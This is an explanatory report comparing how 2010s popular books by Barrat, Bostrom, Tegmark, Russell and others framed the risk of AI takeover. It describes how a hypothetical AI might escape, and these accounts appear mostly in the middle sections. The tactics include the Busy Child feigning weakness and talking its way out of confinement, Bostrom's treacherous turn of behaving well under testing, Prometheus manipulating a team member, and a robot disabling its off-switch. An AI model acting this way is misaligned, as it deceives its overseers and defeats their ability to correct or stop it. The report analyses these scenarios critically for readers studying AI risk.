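# How Popular Nonfiction of the 2010s Presented the Risk of Machine Takeover

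## Which books are these, and what did their readers already know about AI?

In the 2010s, scientists, philosophers, journalists and business people published many books explaining artificial intelligence (AI) to readers without technical training. A few authors warned that machines more capable than people might one day take control from them, an idea previously found mostly in science fiction and among a small circle of researchers. Others saw AI as a labour problem or a way to end scarcity, and some thought the fear of a takeover was confused.

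The books covered here are nonfiction for general readers, published between 2010 and 2019, that make some claim about machines surpassing or displacing people. This excludes textbooks, novels and essay collections, as well as Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which people often group with these books but which date from 2020. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a borderline case, because a university press published it and many general readers find it heavy going. This report includes it because Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay for a US Air Force journal, treats it as popular science alongside works by an inventor and a filmmaker, while granting that it "requires more thought from the reader". A longer list of warnings would include Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* and Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter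 Than Us*, both listed in *The FLI Book Guide* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

Fifteen titles give a fair picture of the range, in four groups according to each author's main argument.

| Group | Book | Year | Author | Profession | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | James Barrat | Documentary filmmaker | Superintelligent machines may be impossible to control |
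| Warning | *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | Control has to come before the machine does |
| Warning | *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Max Tegmark | Physicist | People should decide now which future with AI they want |
| Warning | *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist | Machines should be unsure what people want, and defer to them |
| Business | *The Second Machine Age* | 2014 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee | Economist; management researcher | Digital technology brings growth and spreads it unevenly |
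| Business | *Rise of the Robots* | 2015 | Martin Ford | Software entrepreneur | Automation will reach skilled jobs too |
| Business | *Prediction Machines* | 2018 | Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb | Economists | AI makes prediction cheap |
| Business | *AI Superpowers* | 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee | Venture capitalist | China and the US will lead, and many jobs will go |
| Abundance | *Physics of the Future* | 2011 | Michio Kaku | Physicist | Near-godlike powers by 2100, perhaps a merger with robots |
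| Abundance | *Abundance* | 2012 | Peter Diamandis, Steven Kotler | Entrepreneur; journalist | Technology can meet everyone's basic needs |
| Abundance | *How to Create a Mind* | 2012 | Ray Kurzweil | Inventor | Software can reproduce and extend the brain's methods |
| Sceptical | *Enlightenment Now* | 2018 | Steven Pinker | Psychologist | Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate |
| Sceptical | *Artificial Unintelligence* | 2018 | Meredith Broussard | Data journalist | Computers can do much less than enthusiasts think |
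| Sceptical | *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | 2019 | Melanie Mitchell | Computer scientist | Machines lack common sense, and general AI is far off |
| Sceptical | *Rebooting AI* | 2019 | Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis | Cognitive scientist; computer scientist | Current methods are too brittle to trust |

The groups overlap. The subtitle of *Singularity Rising* (2012), by the economist James Miller, mentions surviving, thriving, riches and danger, and the book would fit about equally well under warning and abundance. Russell, in 2019, was the first of the four warning authors to have made a career in AI research, so the earlier warnings were probably easier to dismiss.

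### Four terms

Authors use the basic terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, but a single system that could learn an unfamiliar card game, draft a lease and diagnose a broken boiler over the phone would come close. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, from physics to negotiation.

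A machine takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the future against human wishes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* gives the example of a system that needs more computing power, so it covers the Earth with data centres and levels cities to make room for them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the usual natural example is a large enough asteroid. The two terms overlap but are not the same. Permanent machine rule over a comfortable but powerless humanity would count as an existential loss even if nobody died.

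### What the writers inherited

The worry about machine takeover is much older than these books. *TASRA (2023)*, a classification of large-scale AI risks, includes a short history that starts with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920 before turning to scientists. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, thought that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip human powers, so that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

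The warning authors rely on an argument from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose a machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat's title, *Our Final Invention*, echoes that phrase. Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

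Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the dark reading in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complaining that Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Vinge used "singularity" for the point where existing models of the world stop working because something smarter than people is driving events, and expected it between 2005 and 2030. The essay already contains much of the later debate. Vinge thought governments could not prevent such machines by banning them, because the military and economic advantage is so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got them first. Vinge also thought engineers could not keep one confined. A person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would, given years of their own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to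 set them free. Nor did Vinge think built-in rules would work, since a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. Vinge considered extinction possible but suspected it might not be the scariest result, given how people treat animals.

Seven years later the alarm reached a large magazine audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and went home with part of his forthcoming book about humans merging with robots. One passage troubled Joy. It described how people could hand decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society grew so complicated that switching them off would amount to suicide. People would drift into this dependence without machines seizing power or anyone voluntarily surrendering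 it. The reader learns only on the next page that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three produce things that copy themselves, so that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research entirely, much as the United States had unilaterally stopped developing biological weapons. This is far more drastic than what most of the warning books propose, and it comes from a working engineer who insisted he was not a Luddite.

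Kurzweil drew the opposite lesson from the same premises. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and expected people to merge with their machines and live as long as they liked. Kurzweil based this on the "law of accelerating returns", under which the rate of progress doubles every decade. The book's most famous number is its estimate, derived from this law, that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The arithmetic works if the first decade already runs at double the pace of 2000, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. Starting the doubling one decade later halves the total, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

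The dates are looser still. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation, and put the singularity at about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the reasoning and traces the later date mostly to extrapolated hardware progress and a guess at how much computation would upend society. Kurzweil also addressed the danger in a chapter on promise and peril, with sections on relinquishment and unfriendly AI. By Kurzweil's own account, the two men agreed that change was exponential but disagreed about what it meant.

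The warning and abundance books divide more or less over that disagreement, but Kurzweil links them personally, since both Joy and Barrat became alarmed after talking to him. Barrat's interest in AI began with an interview with Kurzweil in 2000, as Berke recounts. Macmillan Speakers, the agency that promotes Barrat's talks, says he also interviewed the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, and describes Kurzweil and Brooks as casually optimistic about a future they thought inevitable.

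Meanwhile, a few organisations had taken up the subject. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) dates the Singularity Institute in California to 2000, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to 2005 and the first of the yearly Singularity Summits to 2006. The main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future in 2008 and 2009. The panel's members were fairly sceptical of an intelligence explosion, though some wanted more research on it.

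### The machines readers had seen

Sources disagree about how much of this had reached the public. Barrat told del Valle (2016), in *Filmmaker explores dangers of advanced artificial intelligence*, that the issue had seemed "hugely important and all but unknown". *Artificial Stupidity (2020)* makes the opposite complaint, that people who warn of superintelligence claim to be ignored even though their fears have dominated the public imagination since *Frankenstein*. Both can be true, because nearly everyone knew of Frankenstein's monster but hardly anyone had encountered Good's three steps.

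The real AI systems people had seen could each do only a narrow range of tasks. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and later that year Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a web of numerical connections, won the main photo-labelling contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 for the runner-up. Photo search and face recognition improved quickly afterwards. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players alive, by four games to one.

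None of these systems could do another's job, and no chatbot of the decade could converse on whatever subject a user chose. Siri handled a fixed set of requests. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could continue a paragraph plausibly but soon became incoherent. ChatGPT came out three years after the last book in the table, so readers could judge the idea of general intelligence only by the arguments for it.

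Berke observes that Kurzweil and Barrat both emphasized Watson and Siri. Kurzweil presented them as forerunners of a helpful companion, and Barrat as forerunners of a machine that ignores its instructions and builds copies of itself. Berke objects that Barrat and Bostrom used existing programs only as a sign that full AI was near, and overlooked problems those programs already posed, such as what Siri should say to a suicidal user. This is a fair criticism of the books as guides to the AI of their day, but it does little to weaken their argument, which was about later machines.

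The technical descriptions have aged unevenly. In 2012 Kurzweil proposed building a mind from hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method then common in speech recognition, but neural networks began to replace it that same year. Good's 1965 guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better.

AI experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave median estimates of a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, according to Pueyo. Bostrom had helped run the survey and relied on it in *Superintelligence*.

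### Four questions to put to each book

Communication researchers can compare books that describe the same machines so differently by looking at how each book frames them. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die, 22 percent chose it.

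The four groups answer Entman's questions roughly like this.

| Group | What is the problem? | What causes it? | How bad is it? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | People may lose control to a superintelligence | Its goals differ from ours and it is too capable to correct | Possibly the end of humanity's prospects | Solve the control problem first |
| Business | Workers and firms may fall behind | Cheap automation | Painful for many, but manageable | Retrain, reorganise, share the gains |
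| Abundance | Scarcity, disease and frail bodies | Technology that has not yet spread far enough | Grave, and on its way out | Build faster, and perhaps merge with the machines |
| Sceptical | Hype, and misplaced trust in brittle systems | Muddled ideas about intelligence | Real harm now, takeover remote or incoherent | Better engineering and attention to present harms |

These are simplifications, and Entman adds two cautions that apply to measuring the books' influence. A frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who may already think otherwise, and what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Pueyo points to an omission in the literature on superintelligence, which nearly always presents the danger as a technical failure to give the machine the right goals and leaves out the economy that builds it. In Pueyo's thought experiment, the engineers succeed and the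 machines serve their firms perfectly, but competition rewards whichever firm grows fastest, and most people may still end up unable to afford food.

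## How did the books that warned of a takeover say it would happen?

The four writers who warned of a takeover had to explain how a program in a laboratory could lead to a humanity that no longer decides its own future. Nothing their readers had seen, including Watson and Siri, connected the two, so the writers told stories. Barrat and Tegmark each open with a long one. Bostrom opens with a fable about sparrows and reaches the takeover some chapters later, while Russell mostly does without a plot and relies on short comparisons. The stories differ more than their shared reputation suggests, especially over who takes over.

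### Barrat's machine that wants to leave the lab

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* begins with a scenario in which an AI on a supercomputer is rewriting its own program. Each rewrite takes minutes and raises its intelligence by 3 percent. Its makers, who call it the Busy Child, had let it take in an enormous store of human knowledge over the internet, then disconnected it from every network because they expected an intelligence explosion. While still confined to the lab, it passes human level and within two days is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

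Barrat's figures are consistent with each other. At 3 percent per rewrite, the Busy Child would need about 234 rewrites to become a thousand times more intelligent, or one every twelve minutes for two days. But Barrat assumes, without explaining why, that the 234th improvement is as easy as the first. It is also unclear what is growing by 3 percent. The Busy Child checks itself against IQ tests, but IQ scores only rank people against other people, so no score could mean "a thousand times more intelligent".

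In Barrat's account, the machine tries to get out because doing so serves its goal, not out of resentment. Whatever goal its makers gave it, the machine will pursue that goal better with more energy and computing power, and it will achieve nothing once somebody switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give a machine reasons to survive, gain resources and resist changes to itself. Barrat thinks this also means the makers cannot add friendliness afterwards, since the machine would not let them change its code.

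Barrat compares a confined machine to a person who wakes up in a prison guarded by mice and can talk to them. The prisoner might promise them cheese, or a device that turns their rubbish heaps into cheese. The prisoner might also tell them that the cats are surely building a superintelligence of their own, and offer protection against it. The machine could also use subtler methods, such as running many copies of itself to rehearse its arguments, pretending to have fallen back to the level of ordinary AI so that puzzled engineers reconnect it for tests, or hiding its own compressed code in useful software that it gives them. The guards would have to stop every attempt, because the machine needs to succeed only once.

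After the escape, Barrat's machine hides copies of itself around the internet and seizes the systems that supply electricity, water and communications. It might blackmail people into building what it needs, or persuade them to make microscopic machines that copy themselves and turn all matter into raw material. The waste heat kills whatever the machines have not already taken apart. Barrat writes that machines copying themselves every minute and a half would number 68 billion after ten hours, but they would reach that number in about 54 minutes. Ten hours fits a copying time of about a thousand seconds, the figure in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made such machines famous.

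Barrat is inconsistent about the machine's motives. He writes that it would "bear no ill will" and compares it to a farmer who ploughs up the dens of field mice without hating them. Yet a little earlier he asks what such a machine could come up with if it intended to harm us, and the chapter's last scene has people screaming as tiny machines take them apart. He also calls it a dangerous habit to think of machines as if they were people, shortly after telling readers to put themselves in the machine's shoes. It is hard to see how he could have avoided this, since his imagined prison guarded by mice persuades only because readers bring their own dislike of prisons to it. His claim that nobody can predict a superintelligence's behaviour is also in tension with his verdict that extinction is likely without very careful preparation.

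Barrat mostly wants readers to pay attention. He thinks builders should first settle how a superintelligence will be disposed towards people, and that the public should join the conversation. Many reviewers responded to the suspense. Macmillan's page for the book, *Our Final Invention*, collects praise that calls it a thrilling detective story and promises that readers can skip their coffee. The publisher chose these lines, and the detective-story comparison came from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an institute devoted to the problem. Bailey, a more independent admirer, contrasts the book in *Is Skynet inevitable?* with the 2013 film *Her*, in which a charming operating system outgrows people and harms nobody. Bailey explains that Barrat thinks such hopes are pipe dreams.

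### Bostrom's four phases and the treacherous turn

Bostrom lays out a takeover as a plan with four phases. In the first, human scientists build a "seed AI", a program that can improve itself, but they still do most of the work of improving it. The second begins when the program becomes better at designing AI than they are. Its improvements then speed up further improvements, and it adds other skills that Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as long-range planning, persuasion, hacking, invention and making money.

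In the third phase, the machine makes a long-term plan for reaching its goals and conceals it. If its makers have confined it, it persuades them to give it a connection or hacks its way out. It then quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers, who may not know whom they are helping. In the fourth phase, it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom imagines a sudden strike with self-copying weapons, but he also imagines the machine covering the planet with factories, power stations and computers without attacking anyone, so that people die out because they have nowhere left to live. He offers the weapons only as examples, because he thinks a much cleverer planner would find something better. That is reasonable, but it means that showing one weapon to be impractical doesn't refute the scenario.

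How long this takes depends mainly on the second phase. According to Ilic's *The Intelligence Explosion*, Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff lasting decades, a moderate one lasting months to years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. He thought the slow one least likely. In a fast takeoff, the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which according to *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* means that people can no longer stop the machine from doing as it wishes. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* discusses an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could outrun the rest of the world. The assumption that one could is probably the weakest part of the sequence. If several projects stay roughly level, none of them can prepare in secret and then act as if it had no rivals.

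The best-known part of the story explains why nobody would see the takeover coming. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, Bostrom tells it as a history of the coming decades. AI systems spread into cars, factories and armies. Driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents, and each time the remedy is a smarter system. People conclude from good statistics that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster have been wrong for years. Eventually a team builds a general machine intelligence, tests it in a closed environment and finds it more cooperative with every improvement. When the team lets it out, it turns on them.

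In what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", a weak machine behaves well because good behaviour serves its purposes, and it stops once it is strong enough not to need to. Bostrom also describes a version that few retellings include. A machine that does not care about its own survival, and expects its makers to replace it with a successor that has similar goals, might break down in an interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust the next machine too much. In another version, the machine hides nothing at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful and earn money, until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes into the sponsor's brain instead.

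John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), welcomed much of Bostrom's case but worried that the treacherous turn makes it hard to get evidence that a machine is safe. If a dangerous machine and a safe one both pass every test, the testers learn nothing from a pass. Danaher granted that Bostrom may be right and that people may just have to accept this problem. It is a serious one, though, because anyone who accepts the strongest form of the story can never learn from experience that the machines are safe. Much depends on how well a machine could hide its intentions from people able to study its inner workings. The extract does not settle this, because its researchers judge only behaviour.

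### Paperclips, a mathematical conjecture and an owl

Bostrom's most famous example is a machine that manages a paperclip factory. Its makers give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. In another example, a machine's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computers to help with the calculation.

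These examples make it clear that the danger doesn't depend on malice, because nobody supposes that a paperclip factory hates people. They also show that a limited goal may not be safe. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may go on building better equipment for checking. But the examples are funny and the goal is idiotic, so a reader may conclude that the remedy is to avoid idiotic goals. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* observed that such scenarios "both frighten and amuse". Bostrom later told Ford, who was interviewing leading figures in AI for a book, that the paperclip maker was a "cartoon example" that stood in for a much wider class of failures.

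*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant that will help build nests and keep watch. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed and bad-tempered sparrow, suggests learning how to tame an owl first. The others think that finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl and discover that it is very difficult without one to practise on. Bostrom leaves the ending open and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

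In about a page, the fable explains that Bostrom wants control to come before the machine, and it includes the main difficulty with that order. Unfortunately, owls eat sparrows, so the fable also suggests the kind of natural hostility that the paperclip maker was supposed to remove.

Bostrom had more than one kind of reader in mind. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview, he said he wanted to draw attention to the risk and to make enough progress on it for people to see which research projects to take up next. The second aim helps explain why reviewers disagreed so much about the writing. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* accepted the case for starting work now but found some of the language opaque. *The Telegraph* called the book a hard read. A popular-science review blog thought the first few chapters were for everyone and the rest would suit undergraduates better.

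Other reviewers were unsure whether to read Bostrom's book as philosophy or fiction. *The Economist* said that Bostrom had to spend much of it on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but still thought it valuable. Caspar Henderson in *The Guardian* recalled that predictions of human-level AI had already failed in the 1960s, but advised against dismissing the idea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Machine Smart* traced the theme back to the golems of the Talmud and admired Bostrom's learning. The AI researcher Wilks (2019) was the least impressed, calling the book "much more akin to science fiction" than to a technical or philosophical study in *Danger Ahead With AI*. This seems wrong about the book as a whole, which is mostly distinctions and arguments, but understandable as a reaction to the parts that people quote. PopMatters' *There’s a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book*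 acknowledged the appeal of reading about one's own extinction.

### Tegmark's company that takes over the world

Tegmark and Russell both praised Bostrom's book when it came out, but Tegmark's own *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which the machine never rebels. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. It follows the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company, whose chief executive chose them for idealism as well as talent. Like many physicists on the atomic bomb project, they believe that if they don't build the thing first, somebody worse will. Their AI, Prometheus, has poor social skills but is very good at programming other AI systems. The Omegas designed it that way because they had read Good.

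*Life 3.0* opens with a fictional story about a team called the Omegas, who build an AI named Prometheus. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks. That evening they put it to work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks such as transcribing recordings. They rent computers from Amazon and earn more than two dollars for each dollar they spend. Their money doubles every eight hours until they reach about a million dollars a day, the most they can earn without risking attention.

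Next the Omegas sell films. Prometheus watches a few hundred, learns to predict the reviews and starts producing animated series, which the Omegas attribute to invented studios in places too remote for most journalists to visit. After three months they are taking in more than $100 million a day. Prometheus also writes research reports, which the Omegas pass to engineers who believe colleagues at another site wrote them. Shell companies bring out better batteries, solar panels and drugs. Over the following years robots replace most manual workers, and the companies spend much of their profit on hiring them for community projects.

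Within a year the Omegas own news channels too. The channels are free, have no advertising and do excellent reporting, with a separate channel for each political side in divided countries. The Omegas begin using them to persuade only after about two years, when viewers trust them. The channels then calm old conflicts and promote seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and open borders, most of which weaken governments. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. A charitable alliance of companies gradually takes over the work of states, and most people feel life is improving. Coups or uprisings remove the few rulers who hold out.

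In Tegmark's story, humans seize power with a machine as their adviser, so it is not strictly a machine takeover. Pueyo's complaint that writers on superintelligence leave out the economy applies much less to Tegmark than to the others, because the Omegas use the economy to take power. The story is also frightening in a different way from Barrat's, because no step in it requires new physics or a murderous machine, and many readers will like some of what the Omegas do. Its weak point is secrecy, since the plot needs several years in which no employee talks, no tax inspector traces the money and no rival laboratory catches up.

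SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide, notes that Tegmark returns to the Omegas in the fourth chapter, where Prometheus, the machine, escapes from them. In one version it imitates a team member's dead wife and persuades him to bring in her old laptop. Tegmark explains the motive with a thought experiment in which a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of small children has locked you up and asked you to help humanity flourish. You would want to get out because you could do what they asked much faster from outside. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a critical essay in the *New Left Review*, calls the opening an "Asimov-esque tale" and reports Tegmark's view that Prometheus would eventually escape.

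Tegmark then asks readers how they would like the story to go, and describes a dozen possible futures for them to choose among. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s review, *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose (2017) called the writing lucid but thought the invitation naive, and noted that the website for readers' views was full of promotion for the book. Publishers Weekly's review of *Life 3.0* called the book an "exhilarating, demoralizing primer", but found its call for research on control awkward beside Tegmark's admission that controlling such machines would be almost impossible. That criticism is fair, and it applies to Barrat as well. An author who makes the machine powerful enough to alarm readers may also make it too powerful for them to do anything about.

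### Russell's gorillas and King Midas

Russell's *Human Compatible* begins with a question, while the other books begin with a takeover plot. Russell recalls a David Lodge novel in which a young scholar asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none of them has thought about it. He realized that AI researchers could be asked the same thing, since they had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines but had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig had a closing section on the question in 1995, though it reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought it might be the most important question facing humanity.

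Russell tried the idea out that November on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London, and the book presents it the same way. An advanced alien civilisation emails the United Nations to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office message. The joke is about complacency, but the image gives people decades of warning, which such images usually don't. Russell also points out that people have some say over AI, which they would not have over aliens.

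The gorilla problem appears in the chapter on overly intelligent AI. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The publisher's description of Bostrom's book had already used the comparison in 2014, adding that people, unlike gorillas, get to make the first move. The comparison shows how a species can lose control of its future, without a battle, to another that mostly pays it no attention. It does not explain how machines would turn intelligence into power. Humans overtook gorillas with the help of language, large groups and a great deal of time, as well as individual brainpower.

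Russell explains the mechanism with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, so that even his food and his daughter became gold. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the lesson is that people can never state their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine with a fixed objective will find a way to satisfy the words and ruin what the speaker cared about. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on one of the book's chapters, Russell calls the practice of building machines to pursue an objective somebody else has fixed the "standard model" and warns that success with it could be catastrophic.

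One of Russell's examples is a machine that people ask to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a chemical reaction that does the job quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Another example involves programs that already existed when he wrote. Social media companies set their programs to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that one way for a program to do that is to change users' tastes until they become easier to predict. The example does not show whether this has happened on a large scale, but it applies the Midas story to real programs that are not superintelligent.

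Russell also describes a machine that resists its makers, though his example is the least dramatic of the four. A robot told to fetch the coffee cannot do so if it is dead, so, according to Russell's lecture slides, it must disable its off-switch. In *Scientific American*, Russell curtly dismissed the idea of simply switching a dangerous machine off, because a superintelligence could think of that possibility too. His example resembles Barrat's escape story without the imprisonment, and it is easier to examine because readers can see that the robot would resist just to finish its task, even if it had no wish to live.

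The other three authors mostly leave readers with a problem, while Russell offers a design. The machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences, it should be uncertain what those are, and it should learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is a sign that it has misunderstood something. Midas would survive, because the machine would treat his wish as a clue. As Russell told the Future of Life Institute, "What we ask for is evidence for what we really want." He asks specialists to rethink the foundations of their field, and the public to think about how much it wants machines to do for it. Gilbey's *Human Compatible*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, picks up this second theme. Russell's last chapter cites E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, a story about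 people who depend on a machine they no longer understand, and looks to culture more than to engineering for a remedy.

Reviewers liked the prose of Russell's book. The *Financial Times* praised his "laconic style and dry humour", and *The Guardian* marvelled at jokes in a book about the end of civilisation. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review in *Physics Today*, Dihal (2020) also found the book surprisingly funny, and more practical than Bostrom's or Tegmark's. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued it partly because it showed that leading scientists now thought the subject worth a book. James McConnachie of *The Times* found the technical parts too hard and the philosophical parts too easy. David Leslie, in *Nature*, struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's example of a machine that would suffocate humanity to fix the oceans. Russell would answer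 that a machine can be very good at reaching a goal whether or not the goal is sensible, and the disagreement is about that claim.

### The four stories side by side

| | Barrat (2013) | Bostrom (2014) | Tegmark (2017) | Russell (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | One machine, against its makers | One machine, from the leading project | A secret team in a company, with a machine as adviser; later the machine | Researchers and firms that give machines fixed objectives |
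| What does the machine want? | To survive, improve and gather resources for whatever goal it has | Any final goal at all, such as paperclips | To do what the team asks | Exactly what people asked for |
| How does it gain power? | Talks its way out, then seizes infrastructure and matter | Hides its plan, gathers means, then acts openly | Online chores, films, inventions, news, elections | No single route; it blocks attempts to stop it |
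| How fast? | Two days to a thousand times human level | Possibly days to superintelligence, then an open period of preparation | A weekend to outstrip its makers, then several years | Decades of warning, no timetable afterwards |
| What should the reader do? | Join the conversation and prepare now | Support work on control before anyone builds the machine | Decide which future to aim for | Back a new basis for AI research and guard human autonomy |

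The first row of the table matters most for deciding what to do. If Barrat and Bostrom are right about the source of the danger, engineers who learn to make a machine obey will have removed most of it. In the opening of Tegmark's book, the machine does obey its makers, the Omegas, and the result is a world government that nobody knowingly chose. A better method of control would have helped the Omegas. Readers who took all four books as one warning, as many reviewers did, could easily miss that some of the remedies conflict.

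Barrat and Tegmark both put the reader in the place of a prisoner, an image that goes back to Vinge's prisoner with the slow-thinking masters. Barrat turned the masters into mice, and Tegmark turned them into small children. The image shows well why a clever captive has the advantage over dull guards who must never make a mistake. It is less useful for explaining why the captive wants to leave, because human readers supply their own desire for freedom without noticing. Tegmark's version is the most careful, since it gives the prisoner a reason to leave that comes from the task.

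The assumption that developers would isolate a dangerous machine has also dated. Barrat's engineers cut theirs off from the internet. The Omegas give up a huge market by refusing to sell computer games written by Prometheus, because they cannot be sure what the code would do on a customer's computer. Both authors assumed that developers would be frightened of what they had made. When capable chatbots arrived in the 2020s, companies put them online and charged for access. A machine that nobody has confined does not need to outwit its guards, and the stories made the industry look more cautious than it turned out to be.

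Another version of the takeover begins when somebody switches on a single machine. Yale Scientific's *Book Review* (2015) opens its account of Bostrom in a dimly lit lab in 2114, where scientists applaud as a program comes to life. Bostrom's own story of the treacherous turn starts with years of useful and slightly accident-prone automation, and its point is that there would be no such moment of alarm. Brundage complained that Bostrom's ideas were often mischaracterised. The book is partly to blame, though, because its plot centres on one project and one machine that pulls ahead of everyone. Davis (2014), in *Review of SuperIntelligence*, objected to this picture of an "almost omnipotent" machine arriving soon after the first one of human ability.

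The hardest idea to dispel was that the machine would be malicious. All four authors deny that it would hate anybody, and Barrat names Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, as the mistake to avoid. Dihal retells an episode from Russell's book in which someone at a World Economic Forum meeting asked Russell when superintelligence might arrive. He guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was strictly off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had an article online, still illustrated with rampaging Terminators.

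## How closely did the popular versions follow the technical arguments?

All four authors who warned of takeover said a machine could be dangerous without hating anybody. They drew that idea from a small technical literature in which philosophers and computer scientists had tried to state exactly why. Russell had helped write some of it, and Bostrom had published the core of his argument two years before his book. The popular images mostly keep the main point but drop its conditions, which is a loss because those conditions determine whether a claim applies to the machines that companies now build.

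| Popular image | Technical claim behind it | What the image keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paperclip maker | Orthogonality thesis | A clever machine may want something worthless | The claim is about what is possible, not what is likely |
| The robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead | Instrumental convergence | Survival is useful for almost any goal | How much power a machine would seek, and at what cost to its other goals |
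| The Busy Child rewriting itself | Takeoff speed depends on effort and on resistance | Each improvement helps with the next | Each improvement may also be harder to find |
| The robot that lets its owner switch it off | The off-switch game | Doubt gives a machine a reason to defer | The owner has to choose fairly well |
| King Midas | People cannot state their objectives completely | Literal wishes go wrong | A trained machine may not pursue the stated wish at all |

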